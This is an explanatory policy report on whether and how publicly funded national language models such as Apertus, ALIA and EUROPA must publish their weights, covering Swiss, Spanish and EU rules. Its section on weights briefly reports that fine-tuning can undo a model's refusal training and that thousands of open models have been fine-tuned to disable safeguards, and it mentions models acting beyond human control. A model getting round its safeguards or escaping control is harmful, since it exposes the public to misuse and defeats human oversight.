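# Open-weight release conditions on publicly funded national language models

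## National language models and what it means to open them

A national language model is one that a state funds, wholly or partly, with money or computing time, and intends for its own country or region. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, counted about 63 such projects outside the United States and China in June 2026. Most national models are eventually published as files that anyone may download. Some projects publish because whoever supplied the money or computers required it, and others because the builders or their ministers wanted to. A release condition is a rule, contract term or stated policy that obliges a publicly funded project to publish its model. The funder is the ministry, agency or other public body that provides the money or computing time.

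### Weights

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a likely next fragment of a word, adds it, and repeats until it has an answer. The code that does this is short, and much of it is public. Good models differ from bad ones in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's continuations resemble the text it trained on and, later, the answers its makers prefer. The larger version of Apertus, the Swiss national model, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

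Anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without its maker's help or knowledge. They can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. This takes far less data and computing than the original training and can change how the model behaves. A regional government can fine-tune a general model to translate official documents. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

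Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, because every download is a complete copy. The copies keep working even if the maker removes the original from Hugging Face, the website through which most such models circulate. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month by the count in *Open Technical Problems*, and OpenAI cannot recall any of them. A company that keeps its weights and lets people use the model over the internet can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

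The Swiss team faced a mild form of this problem over privacy. People may ask the developers to delete their personal data, but the developers cannot change copies on other people's machines. On the page that accompanies the weights, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, they therefore ask users to check every six months for a filter that would remove such data from the model's output. The filter did not exist at the time of that release, and when it does, whoever holds a copy of the model will choose whether to use it.

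The permanence of an open-weight release also benefits the holder. Once the weights are on a government's own servers, no supplier can withdraw the model, raise its price or change it. This is a large part of the appeal for states that worry about foreign suppliers, but the same permanence makes a dangerous release impossible to repair.

### Open weights, fully open models and hosted access

Hosted access means using a model through a website or programming interface while the operator keeps the weights. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments that draws on their work on the Singaporean and Swiss models, call it the fastest route and say it needs almost no hardware. However, data must leave the government's network, and security and availability depend on the provider.

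A model has open weights if anyone may download its weights, even if the maker publishes nothing else. Lu and colleagues note that most models marketed as "open-source" are only open-weight, with the training data and process partly hidden. A fully open model comes with its weights, code, documentation and either the training data or a description detailed enough to rebuild that data. An outsider can then check what the model was trained on, including whether the makers respected copyright, and can in principle repeat the training. The data and code add little for someone who wants to misuse a model, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter it, but they matter more to people who want to scrutinise the model or build the next one.

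Providers use the word "open" loosely. The Dutch research organisation TNO found in *Open and European language models* (2026) that providers largely decide for themselves what to call their models, and that some stress the open parts while holding back what a scientist or lawyer would need. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers tried to make usage more consistent, with three months of help from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software. Their document is not binding, but it gives funders four labels to choose from.

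| G7 label | What the developer publishes | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and for training the model, all training data | Open source |
| Open Source AI | The same, with a detailed description in place of any data the developer legally or technically cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and code for running the model | Open source |
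| Weights Available AI | Weights and code for running the model | Restricts use, for example by purpose or country |

The third label is narrower than common usage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download, which also covers the fourth row. If a funder writes "open weights" into a contract without defining the term, it is unclear whether a ban on commercial use would breach the contract. All four rows of the G7 scale describe models whose weights have already been released, which cannot be undone. The weights are the same whatever the licence and accompanying data, which affect what people may lawfully do and how much they can learn.

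### Why states pay

Governments most readily cite language as their motive for building national models. About 90 per cent of the text that goes into popular models is English, according to OSOR's *Case Study on ALIA* (2026), a study from the European Commission's open-source observatory, and the models do worse in languages with less text to learn from. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) places the new models in a long line of state language projects, alongside dictionaries and national text collections. Spending has grown, from the roughly €30,000 a year that Slovakia has spent on its national corpus since 2002 to the almost €10 million a year that Lithuania now spends on language resources and the €1 billion over five years that Spain set aside in 2022. The Spanish plan is also commercial, since one of its stated aims is to dominate AI services in Latin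 America.

The second motive is independence. CNAS estimates that 90 per cent of the computing power for the most advanced AI is in the United States and China, and it attributes the growing number of models that states train from scratch to their fear that a foreign provider might cut them off. In January 2026 the head of Serbia's e-government services presented a new national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty". On a smaller scale, the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents in-house. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

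The third motive is research. Thomas Schulthess, who directs the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, described Apertus as a way to build AI expertise across science, society and industry, not as an ordinary transfer of research into a product. Researchers in Lausanne have since used it as one of the foundations for a set of medical models.

These motives do not all lead to publication. Independence, as most governments understand it, means that the state can run, modify and govern a model at home, which requires only that the state hold the weights. Research is a much more direct reason to publish, because other people cannot study or extend a model they do not have. Language falls somewhere between, since a ministry could serve Basque speakers through a website but would then have to build every application itself. For a government that is free to choose, Lu and colleagues list the benefits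 of openness as outside testing, security audits, free improvements and public trust. They argue that a closed model keeps the design under the state's control and away from people who would retrain it for harm, and that a country that publishes its training data gives away what made its model distinctive. A state that has paid for a model must therefore still decide whether to publish it, unless its own rules already require or forbid publication.

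### Four national models

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which the United Arab Emirates backs, trained the Falcon family of models from scratch, mainly on English text, and published the weights. A 2024 table in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, lists the cost as undisclosed but probably significant.

AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, led the development of GPT-SW3, a model that covers Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English. The work used Berzelius, a Swedish supercomputer. Lawfare traced about $560,000 of the funding to the Swedish government, found the rest of the budget mostly undisclosed, and classed the model as open.

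Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the announcement of the first release, CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU hours, the ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities, gave money, and the telecommunications company Swisscom contributed as a partner. Swisscom (2025) reported that the team published two sizes of the model on 2 September 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Along with the weights, the team released the training code, scripts that rebuild the training data, and snapshots of the model from partway through training. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026 and also handles images and sound.

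ALIA is Spain's national language model project, directed by the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) builds the models on its MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. OSOR puts the development phase at about €10 million, from the national budget and the European Regional Development Fund, and BSC's *ALIA, la primera infraestructura pública, abierta y multilingüe de IA en Europa* describes the funding as entirely public. The main model, ALIA-40B, was trained on 9.37 trillion tokens covering 35 European languages and 92 programming languages. Its weights and training code are under Apache 2.0, but its training data is under a mix of licences, so OSOR places ALIA in the second of the G7's four tiers.

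### How common open release is

The best count comes from the CNAS index, which held 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions as of January 2026, 50 of them language models. Pablo Chavez, one of the index's three authors, breaks down the release status of those 50 projects in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026).

| Release status | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weights under a permissive licence | 26 | 52% |
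| Weights public, with restrictions | 11 | 22% |
| Announced as open, not yet published | 6 | 12% |
| Closed | 3 | 6% |
| Unclear | 4 | 8% |

Chavez adds the first three rows together and reports that 43 of the 50 projects, or 86 per cent, are open or have promised to be. Without the promises, the figure is 37, or 74 per cent. Only three projects were clearly closed.

According to its methodology note, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only projects that have an explicit national purpose and date from December 2022 or later. Each project must have a documented act of government behind it, such as a law, contract or grant, and an actual contribution of money, computing time or institutional support. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $250,000 for a model. The researchers work first from official publications, check them against press reports, and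 drop projects with thin documentation.

Several of these choices probably raise the open share. Closed models for internal government use leave few public traces, so they are more likely to fail the documentation test or escape the researchers' notice. The team also monitors Hugging Face, which hosts open models but not closed ones. Research grants count only if they directly fund national capability, and the note's example of a qualifying model is a programme "with public access or service obligations". A grant-funded model without such obligations could easily be excluded. None of this is likely to overturn a majority of 37 to 3, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact percentage.

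The larger gap, for release conditions, is that the index records each project's licence but not the reason for it. An Apache 2.0 entry could reflect a funding law, a grant agreement or a professor's preference. Many of the 50 projects started from another developer's published model, and Chavez observes that these generally release under that model's licence. Some of the 11 restricted cases may therefore reflect terms written by Meta or another company, with no decision by the funder. The index also counts a modest fine-tuning project and a South Korean model of 519 billion weights as one project each. It has grown since January, to 184 projects in the June 2026 edition, and the breakdown above does not cover the additions.

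### A rule for harmless models

Open release has been an easy policy so far because the models are weak by the standards of the field, and someone looking for help with a crime has better tools available. CNAS judges that every national model that a state trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Imanol Schlag, a leader of the Swiss project, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

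That may not last. Chavez lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as countries with projects that aim at the frontier. Models near the frontier begin to show hazardous capability, meaning the ability to give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, or to act beyond human control. Meta's 2026 model, Muse Spark, reached this point. Before adding safeguards, Meta found that the model crossed its "high risk" threshold for chemistry and biology, and Alexandr Wang, its AI chief, said the model was not suitable for open release in its current form. Meta could withhold the weights because it had not promised to release them, but a university that had trained the same model under a release condition might have had to publish them.

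A openness rule written for harmless models may not work for dangerous ones. It might be so strict that a laboratory has to publish a model it knows to be dangerous, or so weak that the government drops it the first time a minister becomes worried. In the second case, the researchers and companies that relied on the promise of openness would never have had much assurance.

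## Finding where the duty to publish comes from

A laboratory that publishes its models only by habit can withhold the weights of a dangerous one and explain why afterwards. If a law or contract requires publication, the laboratory needs an exception or the other party's consent to withhold them. Project teams do not always know which case applies to them, because ministers and researchers promise that a model "will be open" in both.

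### Six sources, from statute to custom

A duty to publish, or the appearance of one, can come from six places. They appear here in order of legal force, strongest first.

| Source | Who could enforce it | What could follow if the project ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A supervising ministry, an auditor or a court, if the law gives them the power | Anything from a court order to nothing |
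| Funding call and grant agreement | The funder | Smaller payments, an end to the grant, a demand for money back |
| Terms for using a public supercomputer | The computing centre, or the body that allocates its time | Loss of the remaining hours, refusal of the next application |
| Licence of a base model | Whoever holds the rights in the base model | A legal claim, loss of the right to use the base model |
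| Stated policy of a ministry or institute | The minister or the head of the institute | An internal reprimand, public embarrassment |
| Custom | Nobody | Criticism from other researchers |

A source near the top of the table can still be weak in practice. Some statutes carry no penalty, whereas a university feels the effect at once when a funder withholds the final payment. Contracts are also easier to change. A funder and a university that both fear what a model can do may amend their grant agreement within days, but officials generally cannot waive a statute, so it must already contain an exception that fits the case.

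Requirements in a funding call normally bind a project only if the signed agreement includes them. That agreement often includes the applicants' own project description, so a promise to publish that researchers added to impress reviewers can become a duty. The terms attached to supercomputer time are easy to overlook because no money changes hands. A computing centre has little leverage over a team that has finished training and wants no more computing time, but most national projects want more for the next version.

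A base model's licence usually sets conditions on how a project may publish its own version, but rarely requires it to publish. Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, a ministry can fine-tune a model and keep the result to itself. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source on the same terms. One of them, the AGPL, extends this requirement to anyone who lets others use the modified version over a network. Lawyers have not settled what counts as the "source" of a language model, but even on the widest reading, a project that neither distributes its model nor lets others use it over a network has no duty to publish it.

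An institution's stated policy binds its staff, but the institution can change it. Custom is not binding, though it may explain many of the open releases that CNAS counted.

To find out which of these applies to a given model, someone who has to judge a release condition can work through five steps.

1. Collect the signed documents from every body that supplied money, computing time, data or a base model. Press releases and speeches are useful only for locating them.
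2. Find the sentence that creates the obligation, and note who must act and what they must publish. A duty to publish "source code", "research data" or "results" may or may not extend to weights.
3. Read the exceptions, and establish who decides whether one applies.
4. Look for a deadline. Without one, a project can postpone publication for years without openly refusing.
5. Identify who could complain if the weights never appeared, and what that person could do about it.

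The fifth step, which asks what would happen if the project announced that it would withhold the weights, usually decides the matter. The project has a duty to publish if the funder could reclaim money, but publishing is only a habit if all anyone could do is ask for an explanation.

### "Public money, public code"

Governments and researchers who defend open release often rely on an argument that campaigners first made about ordinary software. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that promotes software anyone may use and change, launched its campaign with 31 organisations in September 2017 (FSFE, *Public Money?*, 2017). Within days, nearly 40 organisations and over 6,200 individuals had signed its open letter (Creative Commons, 2017). The FSFE now lists 238 organisations and 39,156 individuals.

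The argument runs in four steps:

1. Public bodies live on taxes, so they must spend as efficiently as they can.
2. Software costs money to write and almost nothing to copy. If a city pays for a program under a free licence, every other city can use it without paying again. Under a proprietary licence, each city pays separately and becomes dependent on one supplier.
3. People who can read the code can check it. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, stressed that authorities could then close back doors and security holes without relying on a single provider. Edward Snowden, who supported the launch, pointed to the hospitals, car factories and shipping firms that flaws in proprietary software had knocked offline that year.
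4. Whenever public money pays for software, therefore, the public should receive the code, with the right to use, study, share and improve it.

EFF, the American digital-rights organisation, defended the FSFE's campaign by arguing that taxpayers should have free access to the code they fund, just as they should to the research they fund. The campaign's demand was narrower than its slogan. The FSFE (2017) wanted European legislators to adopt a rule for publicly financed software "developed for public sector", meaning the programs that governments use in their own work. A national language model often comes out of a research grant and serves companies and citizens as well as officials, so applying the slogan to such a model relies more on EFF's analogy with research than on the campaign's demand.

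### Does the argument extend to weights?

The first two steps apply well to language models. Training a model is expensive and copying it costs almost nothing, so the canton of Ticino could build its translation system on Apertus without paying to train the model again.

The efficiency argument is stronger for weights than for code. Anyone with a program's source code can rebuild it in minutes, but someone with only a model's training code and data must pay for the whole training run again. A state that published everything except the weights would withhold most of what its taxpayers had paid for.

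The third step is harder to justify because it assumes that people can read what the state publishes. A programmer can spot a back door by reading source code, but nobody can read weights that way. Open-source advocates reply that openness never depended on reading alone. With the weights, outsiders can run a model on thousands of test questions, examine its internal workings and retrain it. According to *Open Source AI* (2026), an overview from Bern University of Applied Sciences, the Open Source Initiative wants open-source principles to apply to AI, with the data, code, architecture and parameters all published, but this use of "open source" is not yet established.

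This is a good reply, but it supports fully open models better than open weights, because an auditor would most want to see the training data. A funder that relies on the auditing argument should ask for that data as well.

Critics also object that nobody can patch a published model. Advocates can answer that old versions of ordinary software stay in circulation too, and nobody concludes that governments should hide their code. This answer works for ordinary defects but not for misuse. If Apertus translates badly into Romansh, its makers can publish a better version, and users will want it. People also have reason to fix a security hole in a program they run, because it harms them. But someone who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

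The most serious difficulty is that a model can be misused without being flawed. Snowden's case for openness was that more readers would find more mistakes. But a model that gives accurate instructions for making a toxin is working as designed, so more readers would not find a bug to fix. Advocates usually reply that chemistry textbooks and encryption software can also be misused without being flawed, and that a release does harm only if it gives people something they could not get elsewhere. They add that release also helps defenders, because outsiders can test the model. These replies are strong for today's national models, but they would weaken if a state-funded model were more capable than any that people can already download.

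The doctrine therefore supports a strong presumption in favour of publishing weights, but a serious danger can override it. The doctrine starts from the premise that officials must spend taxes in the public's interest. On that premise, they cannot justify a release whose likely harm to the public exceeds the savings from reuse.

### Article 9 of the Swiss act

Switzerland has written the doctrine into law, with exceptions. Article 9 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesgesetz über den Einsatz elektronischer Mittel zur Erfüllung von Behördenaufgaben* (2023), or EMBAG, requires federal authorities to disclose the source code of software that they develop or commission to carry out their tasks. They must let anyone use, develop and pass on the software without charging licence fees. A licence that forbids commercial use would therefore breach the normal rule.

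An authority that buys standard software without customisation remains free to choose a proprietary product, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Information sheet* for project managers. Some press coverage overstated the duty. Tom's Hardware's *Switzerland mandates government agencies use open-source software*, for example, extended it to the software that agencies use.

Article 9 has two exceptions, for the rights of third parties and for "security-relevant reasons". Third-party rights matter whenever a project starts from someone else's model, because the licence may restrict what an authority can pass on. EMBAG does not define security-relevant reasons. The wording is broad enough that a careful official could reasonably apply it to a model that helps with biological weapons, though the drafters may have had in mind code whose publication would help someone break into a government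 system. On that narrower reading, the exception would not cover a model that endangers the public without exposing a government system. Either exception may "exclude or restrict" disclosure, so an authority could publish part of a system and hold back the rest.

The authority that built the software decides whether an exception applies, and the checklist it fills in serves as its justification for not publishing. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Strategic Guidelines for Open Source Software in the Federal Administration* (2025) describes release as "generally mandatory" and adds that there is no centralised responsibility for compliance. The guidelines have the status of a recommendation. Article 9 contains no deadline and no penalty. Its only provision on disputes sends those between licensors and licensees to the civil courts, which does not help someone to whom an authority has refused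 the code.

Article 9 is therefore a statutory duty with weak enforcement. It is unlikely to force a federal office to publish a dangerous model, since the office could invoke security and approve its own reasoning. For the same reason, a company that relies on continued publication has little protection against an office that uses the exception merely out of caution.

### Whether the act reaches Apertus

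ETH Zurich and EPFL are within the general scope of EMBAG. The act covers the central federal administration and its decentralised units, which are more independent bodies and include both universities, according to the official list on Fedlex. The government had proposed to choose which decentralised units the act would cover, but Parliament included all of them and let the government make exceptions. This wider scope took effect on 1 May 2025, four months before the first release of Apertus.

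The exceptions are in the Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über die digitalen Dienste und die digitale Transformation in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), the ordinance that implements the act. An annex exempts three bodies from Article 9 entirely: the service that monitors post and telecommunications, the nuclear safety inspectorate, and the funds for decommissioning nuclear plants. The universities are not on that list, but Article 3 of the ordinance exempts software that a decentralised unit develops in the course of research. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Erläuternder Bericht zur Digitalisierungsverordnung* (2025), the official commentary, gives freedom of research as the reason and leaves each unit to decide whether the exemption applies. In the same passage, officials call the principle behind Article 9 "Public Money = Public Code".

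Apertus probably falls under this exemption because it is a university project. This is an inference from the ordinance, and a lawyer could argue that Apertus is more than research because a telecommunications company helps to distribute it. If the exemption applies, EMBAG did not require the universities to publish the model. Any duty to publish would have to come from a grant or computing agreement. Without such a duty, the universities chose the Apache licence themselves.

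### Whether the act covers weights

For models outside research, the duty to publish depends on whether weights count as source code. Article 9 does not mention models, parameters or weights. Programmers write source code and can read it, whereas a training run produces weights automatically, so the natural reading of the article excludes weights. The Swiss Federal Chancellery also tells the public that open source does not mean publishing the data that a program uses and stores, and weights arguably resemble such data more than they resemble code. The best counter-argument is based on the article's purpose. A language model does nothing without its weights, so an office that published only the short program that runs it would disclose very little.

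Two other articles of EMBAG come closer. Article 10 requires federal units to publish structured collections of electronic data that they generate in their legal tasks. Counting weights as such data would be a stretch. It would not help with Apertus, because the ordinance excludes research data, and it would not help much elsewhere, because Article 10 expressly denies anyone a legal right to the data. Article 17 allows the government to give one-off aid to digital projects of high public interest, and lets people freely use the "results" of projects that receive it. Weights are plainly results, and the article has no security exception. But it creates only a freedom to use the results, with no express duty to publish them, and it covers only projects aided under that article.

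If a federal office fine-tuned Apertus to draft replies to citizens' letters, it would have to publish the code it wrote but could probably keep the weights private, especially if it had trained them on confidential correspondence. Ticino, which did something similar for translation, has no duty to publish under EMBAG, because Article 9 binds federal authorities and not cantons.

### The European open-science rule

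Regulation (EU) 2021/695, which established the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme for 2021 to 2027, makes open access the general rule for research data, on the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The grant agreement makes this a contractual duty for researchers. A project that does not open its data must justify this in its data management plan, which the funder can read. If it ignores the duty, the funder may reduce the grant. The rule therefore has more practical force than Article 9, although its text looks weaker because it lets researchers keep data closed for so many reasons.

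Horizon researchers may withhold data to protect their legitimate interests, including commercial exploitation, or for reasons of privacy, confidentiality, trade secrets, intellectual property, the Union's competitive interests or security rules. Switzerland's EMBAG has no counterpart to the commercial ground, so a federal office could not withhold its code in order to sell a product built on it, as a Horizon consortium could with its data.

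The European wording refers to security *rules*, which suggests that a team wanting to withhold something as dangerous would need to point to an existing restriction and could not rely on its own finding of a hazard. The regulation presents the list as examples, however, so a team could still argue that a serious risk of misuse is another constraint of the same kind. "As closed as necessary" also favours partial measures, so a consortium that feared misuse of one dataset would have to consider giving vetted researchers access before withholding it entirely.

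The regulation requires scientific publications and research data to be open, but only encourages other open-science practices. This general rule probably does not require a team to publish its model's weights. A funder could argue that it does, because weights are digital information which the project generated, and other scientists cannot check the published results without them. The team could reply that a trained model is a tool, made from data and distinct from it. The team's argument is stronger, since the standard grant agreement treats the tools that people need to reuse data separately from the data itself, and asks only for information about them. The regulation does let the Commission add open-science obligations in particular calls, so a funder that wants weights from a Horizon project should name them explicitly in the call and the grant agreement.

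## What programmes in Europe and the Americas require

The European Commission has begun to name models explicitly in its calls. Since late 2023, it has run two competitions and a grant call for large language models, each with different release terms. Of the two competitions, the one for much larger models has stricter terms.

### The Large AI Grand Challenge

In November 2023 the European Commission opened a competition for time on European supercomputers. According to the Commission's *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing*, only small or medium-sized enterprises applying alone and working on civil applications could enter. Applicants had to propose training a language model of at least 30 billion weights from scratch. Each winner would receive €250,000 and two million GPU hours on LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy, to use within twelve months.

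The organisers received 94 proposals, and in June 2024 the Commission presented the awards to four companies: Lingua Custodia (France), Textgain (Belgium), Tilde (Latvia) and Unbabel (Portugal). Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that placed fifth, then received funding and 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5.

According to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, an article on the Commission's research portal, CORDIS, the companies "will have to" release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. LUMI, the Finnish computing centre, wrote only that the winners "are expected to" do so, and the Commission used the same softer wording in its launch text, which IEU Monitoring reposted. Because the announcements differ on whether this condition is binding, someone judging it would need the signed prize agreement.

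Even the stricter wording imposed only a light duty, because a company that wanted to keep its model could write a paper instead without giving a reason. The findings option was therefore a complete exception, whether the motive was commercial secrecy or safety, and nobody had to define danger or appoint someone to judge it. The Commission was probably thinking of start-ups that needed something to sell. A non-commercial licence also suits such companies, since they can publish the weights and still charge business customers. However, it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of an open-source licence, and a model released under it would be "Weights Available AI" on the G7 scale.

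Tilde went further than required when it published TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model, in September 2025 under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The next competition, which opened on 13 February 2026, removed the choice by making openness a condition of entry, so publishing only a paper would not be enough. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from Cineca, the Italian computing centre that hosts Leonardo, lists full alignment with the EU's AI Act and with "Open Science principles (including open weights and architecture)" among the benchmarks the model "must meet". The European Digital SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* includes a commitment to "broad community access to resulting models" in the eligibility criteria.

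The model must have at least 400 billion weights, over thirteen times the earlier minimum. A private company had to lead the bid, all industrial partners had to be under EU control, and applicants needed a record of building models with more than 100 billion weights. The single winner receives up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for one year. EuroHPC is the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers, and it has procured 12 machines so far (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

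On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn with two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reports that the model will have about 500 billion weights. Domyn has already begun training and plans to present the model in June 2027, according to *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (Portfolio, 2026), which cites a Financial Times interview with Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka.

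Descriptions of what EUROPA will publish vary a good deal. *Turning strategy into action* (European Commission, 2026) describes a call for a project "expected to deliver open models" for public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. The award announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (European Commission, 2026), describes the model as "open-source" and "openly available". Sharka went further, telling Reuters that the model would be fully open-source and reproducible, and that companies and governments could run it on their own infrastructure at no cost (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*).

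These promises would give outsiders different things. "Open weights and architecture" covers the weights and the network's design, while the reproducible model that Sharka described would be close to fully open. If Domyn published the weights but kept its data secret, it would break Sharka's promise but probably not the competition's condition. Neither the Commission nor Cineca named a licence, so "open weights" might allow a ban on commercial use, although such a ban would be hard to reconcile with a model meant for European businesses.

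The promise matters more here than it would for a university, because a firm like Domyn has no strong custom of full publication to guide it if the written duty turns out to be vague. Domyn, called iGenius until recently, sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry, and its announcement describes its products as "proprietary, fully governable solutions" (Domyn, 2026). Some of its earlier models reach customers as packaged services from Nvidia, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

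Its funder also loses most of its leverage before release, because the state contributes computing time, which the consortium will have used by the time it has a model to publish. Domyn also has private backers, including G42 of Abu Dhabi, and would not tell Reuters how much money it has. EuroHPC could keep some leverage by reserving part of the allocation for work after release, or by making release a condition of access to later calls.

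### Whether EUROPA could withhold a dangerous model

The public announcements from the Commission, EuroHPC and Cineca include no security exception, but they are summaries. Cineca required applicants to read a separate Guide for Applicants, and any exception would be in that guide or in the agreement that the consortium signed. Anyone judging whether EUROPA's duty is absolute would need to see both documents.

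If neither contains an exception, Domyn's lawyers could still make two arguments from the announced terms. One is that the phrase "Open Science principles" includes the qualification in the Horizon Europe rule, "as closed as necessary". But the bracket after that phrase names weights. A court or an official would ordinarily give specific words more force than a general phrase, and letting the winner withhold its weights would leave the bracket with little effect.

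The better argument rests on the AI Act, with which the model must also comply. The act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce the risks they create. It exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk. If tests showed that EUROPA's model gave serious help with a biological weapon, and nobody could find a safeguard that survived fine-tuning, the consortium could argue that it cannot both publish the weights and comply with the act, and that legislation overrides the competition's terms.

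This argument also has a gap. The act requires developers to mitigate risk but does not forbid them to publish weights, so the Commission could answer that the consortium should filter its training data, retrain the model or publish a weaker version. Two general clauses are a weak basis for an argument in a dispute with a deadline, and the Commission could have written an explicit exception in one sentence.

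The Commission asked for a model that could "outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks", and it measured ambition by the number of weights. That number is a rough guide to capability, since the call favours a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only part of its weights for each word. As Reuters noted, size alone does not determine whether a model matches the leading systems, and EUROPA may well end up far behind them. But if the project did everything its funder asked, it would produce a European model at the frontier, with a duty to publish the weights and no public rule for what to do if they were dangerous. The smaller models of 2023 posed much less risk, and their developers could easily avoid the duty to publish.

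*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) proposes a stricter requirement. It urges the EU to adopt the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI as a "funding floor", the minimum a funded project must publish, and to reward projects that go beyond it. This would end the confusion over terms and require code and information about training data, which the Frontier challenge's "open weights and architecture" leaves out. It would also rule out non-commercial licences, and probably any scheme in which users need approval first, because the definition requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission. That is a gain for weak models, but for dangerous ones it would remove the options between open and closed release unless the floor included an exception.

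### OpenEuroLLM

The Commission set different terms again when it provided money. In February 2024 it opened a call under Digital Europe, its programme for deploying digital technology, for a project to scale up an existing European model and "release it under an open licence". EuroAccess's summary lists a budget of €25 million and a funding rate of 50 per cent, or 75 per cent for small companies. ERRIN's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* reproduces the call's purpose, which was to let public and private users, particularly small European companies, train the model further for their own needs.

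The wording does not say whether an "open licence" must permit commercial use, but that purpose implies that it must, because a small company could not build a product on a model with a non-commercial licence. Only three months earlier, the Commission had launched the Large AI Grand Challenge, which let models count as "open-source" even if their licences banned commercial use. Anyone reading an EU release condition should therefore interpret "open" according to the purpose of the particular call.

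OpenEuroLLM is very probably the project that this call funded, since its aim and timing match. It brings together 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres. According to LUMI, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it and Peter Sarlin of AMD Silo AI in Finland co-leads it. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes the models as "truly open", including their data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. The group has put its training code and a catalogue of its training data on GitHub, and its site presents a model with 9 billion weights, called Prelude, and a training run for a model with 32 billion.

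If the call applies, it requires an open licence, while releasing the data, code and documentation is mostly the group's own promise. That promise may also be binding if the grant agreement incorporates the group's proposal. A duty to publish has little practical effect, because OpenEuroLLM's members include many universities whose researchers want other people to use the work, and a model with 32 billion weights is unlikely to be dangerous by current standards.

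### Apertus, ALIA and Amália

Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest case of openness by choice. The Swiss statute probably did not require release, and the two universities that built Apertus published far more than any known rule required. The agreement for the computing time could still contain a release condition, but that would be odd, because ETH Zurich, one of the two universities, runs the computing centre that supplied the time and would be imposing the condition on itself.

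The Apertus team must decide for each version whether to release the weights. The Apache 2.0 licence on the first release gives everyone permanent rights in that release but does not oblige the team to publish the next. When the team brought out Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, it was free under that licence to withhold the weights. It could also withhold a later version that turned out to be hazardous, without needing an exception. Companies and offices that build on Apertus have only the team's reputation and stated aims to assure them of updates.

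Spain's ALIA also seems to be open by policy, since the government pays for the model and directs the project. Article 157 of Spain's public sector law, Law 40/2015, requires administrations to share applications they own with other administrations on request, unless the associated information has special legal protection. It also allows them to declare such applications open source, but does not require it. If the law covers language models at all, the state would have to share ALIA with a regional government that asked for it, but could choose whether to publish it.

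The government could easily close ALIA, because the minister who promised openness can revise the promise, and a company that had relied on it would have no contract to enforce. The European Regional Development Fund paid part of the cost, so an auditor could ask whether a closed model still served the purpose of the funding. The training data limits openness in a different way. It carries mixed licences, so the builders could not have released all of it under Apache 2.0.

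Portugal's prime minister, Luís Montenegro, announced Amália, a model for European Portuguese, in November 2024. The government set aside about €5.5 million from the country's share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund and planned a complete version for mid-2026. A group of Portuguese universities and research centres has developed the model, partly by building on EuroLLM, an earlier European model under a permissive licence. Amália's makers describe it as open source, but neither that description nor EuroLLM's licence obliges them to publish it.

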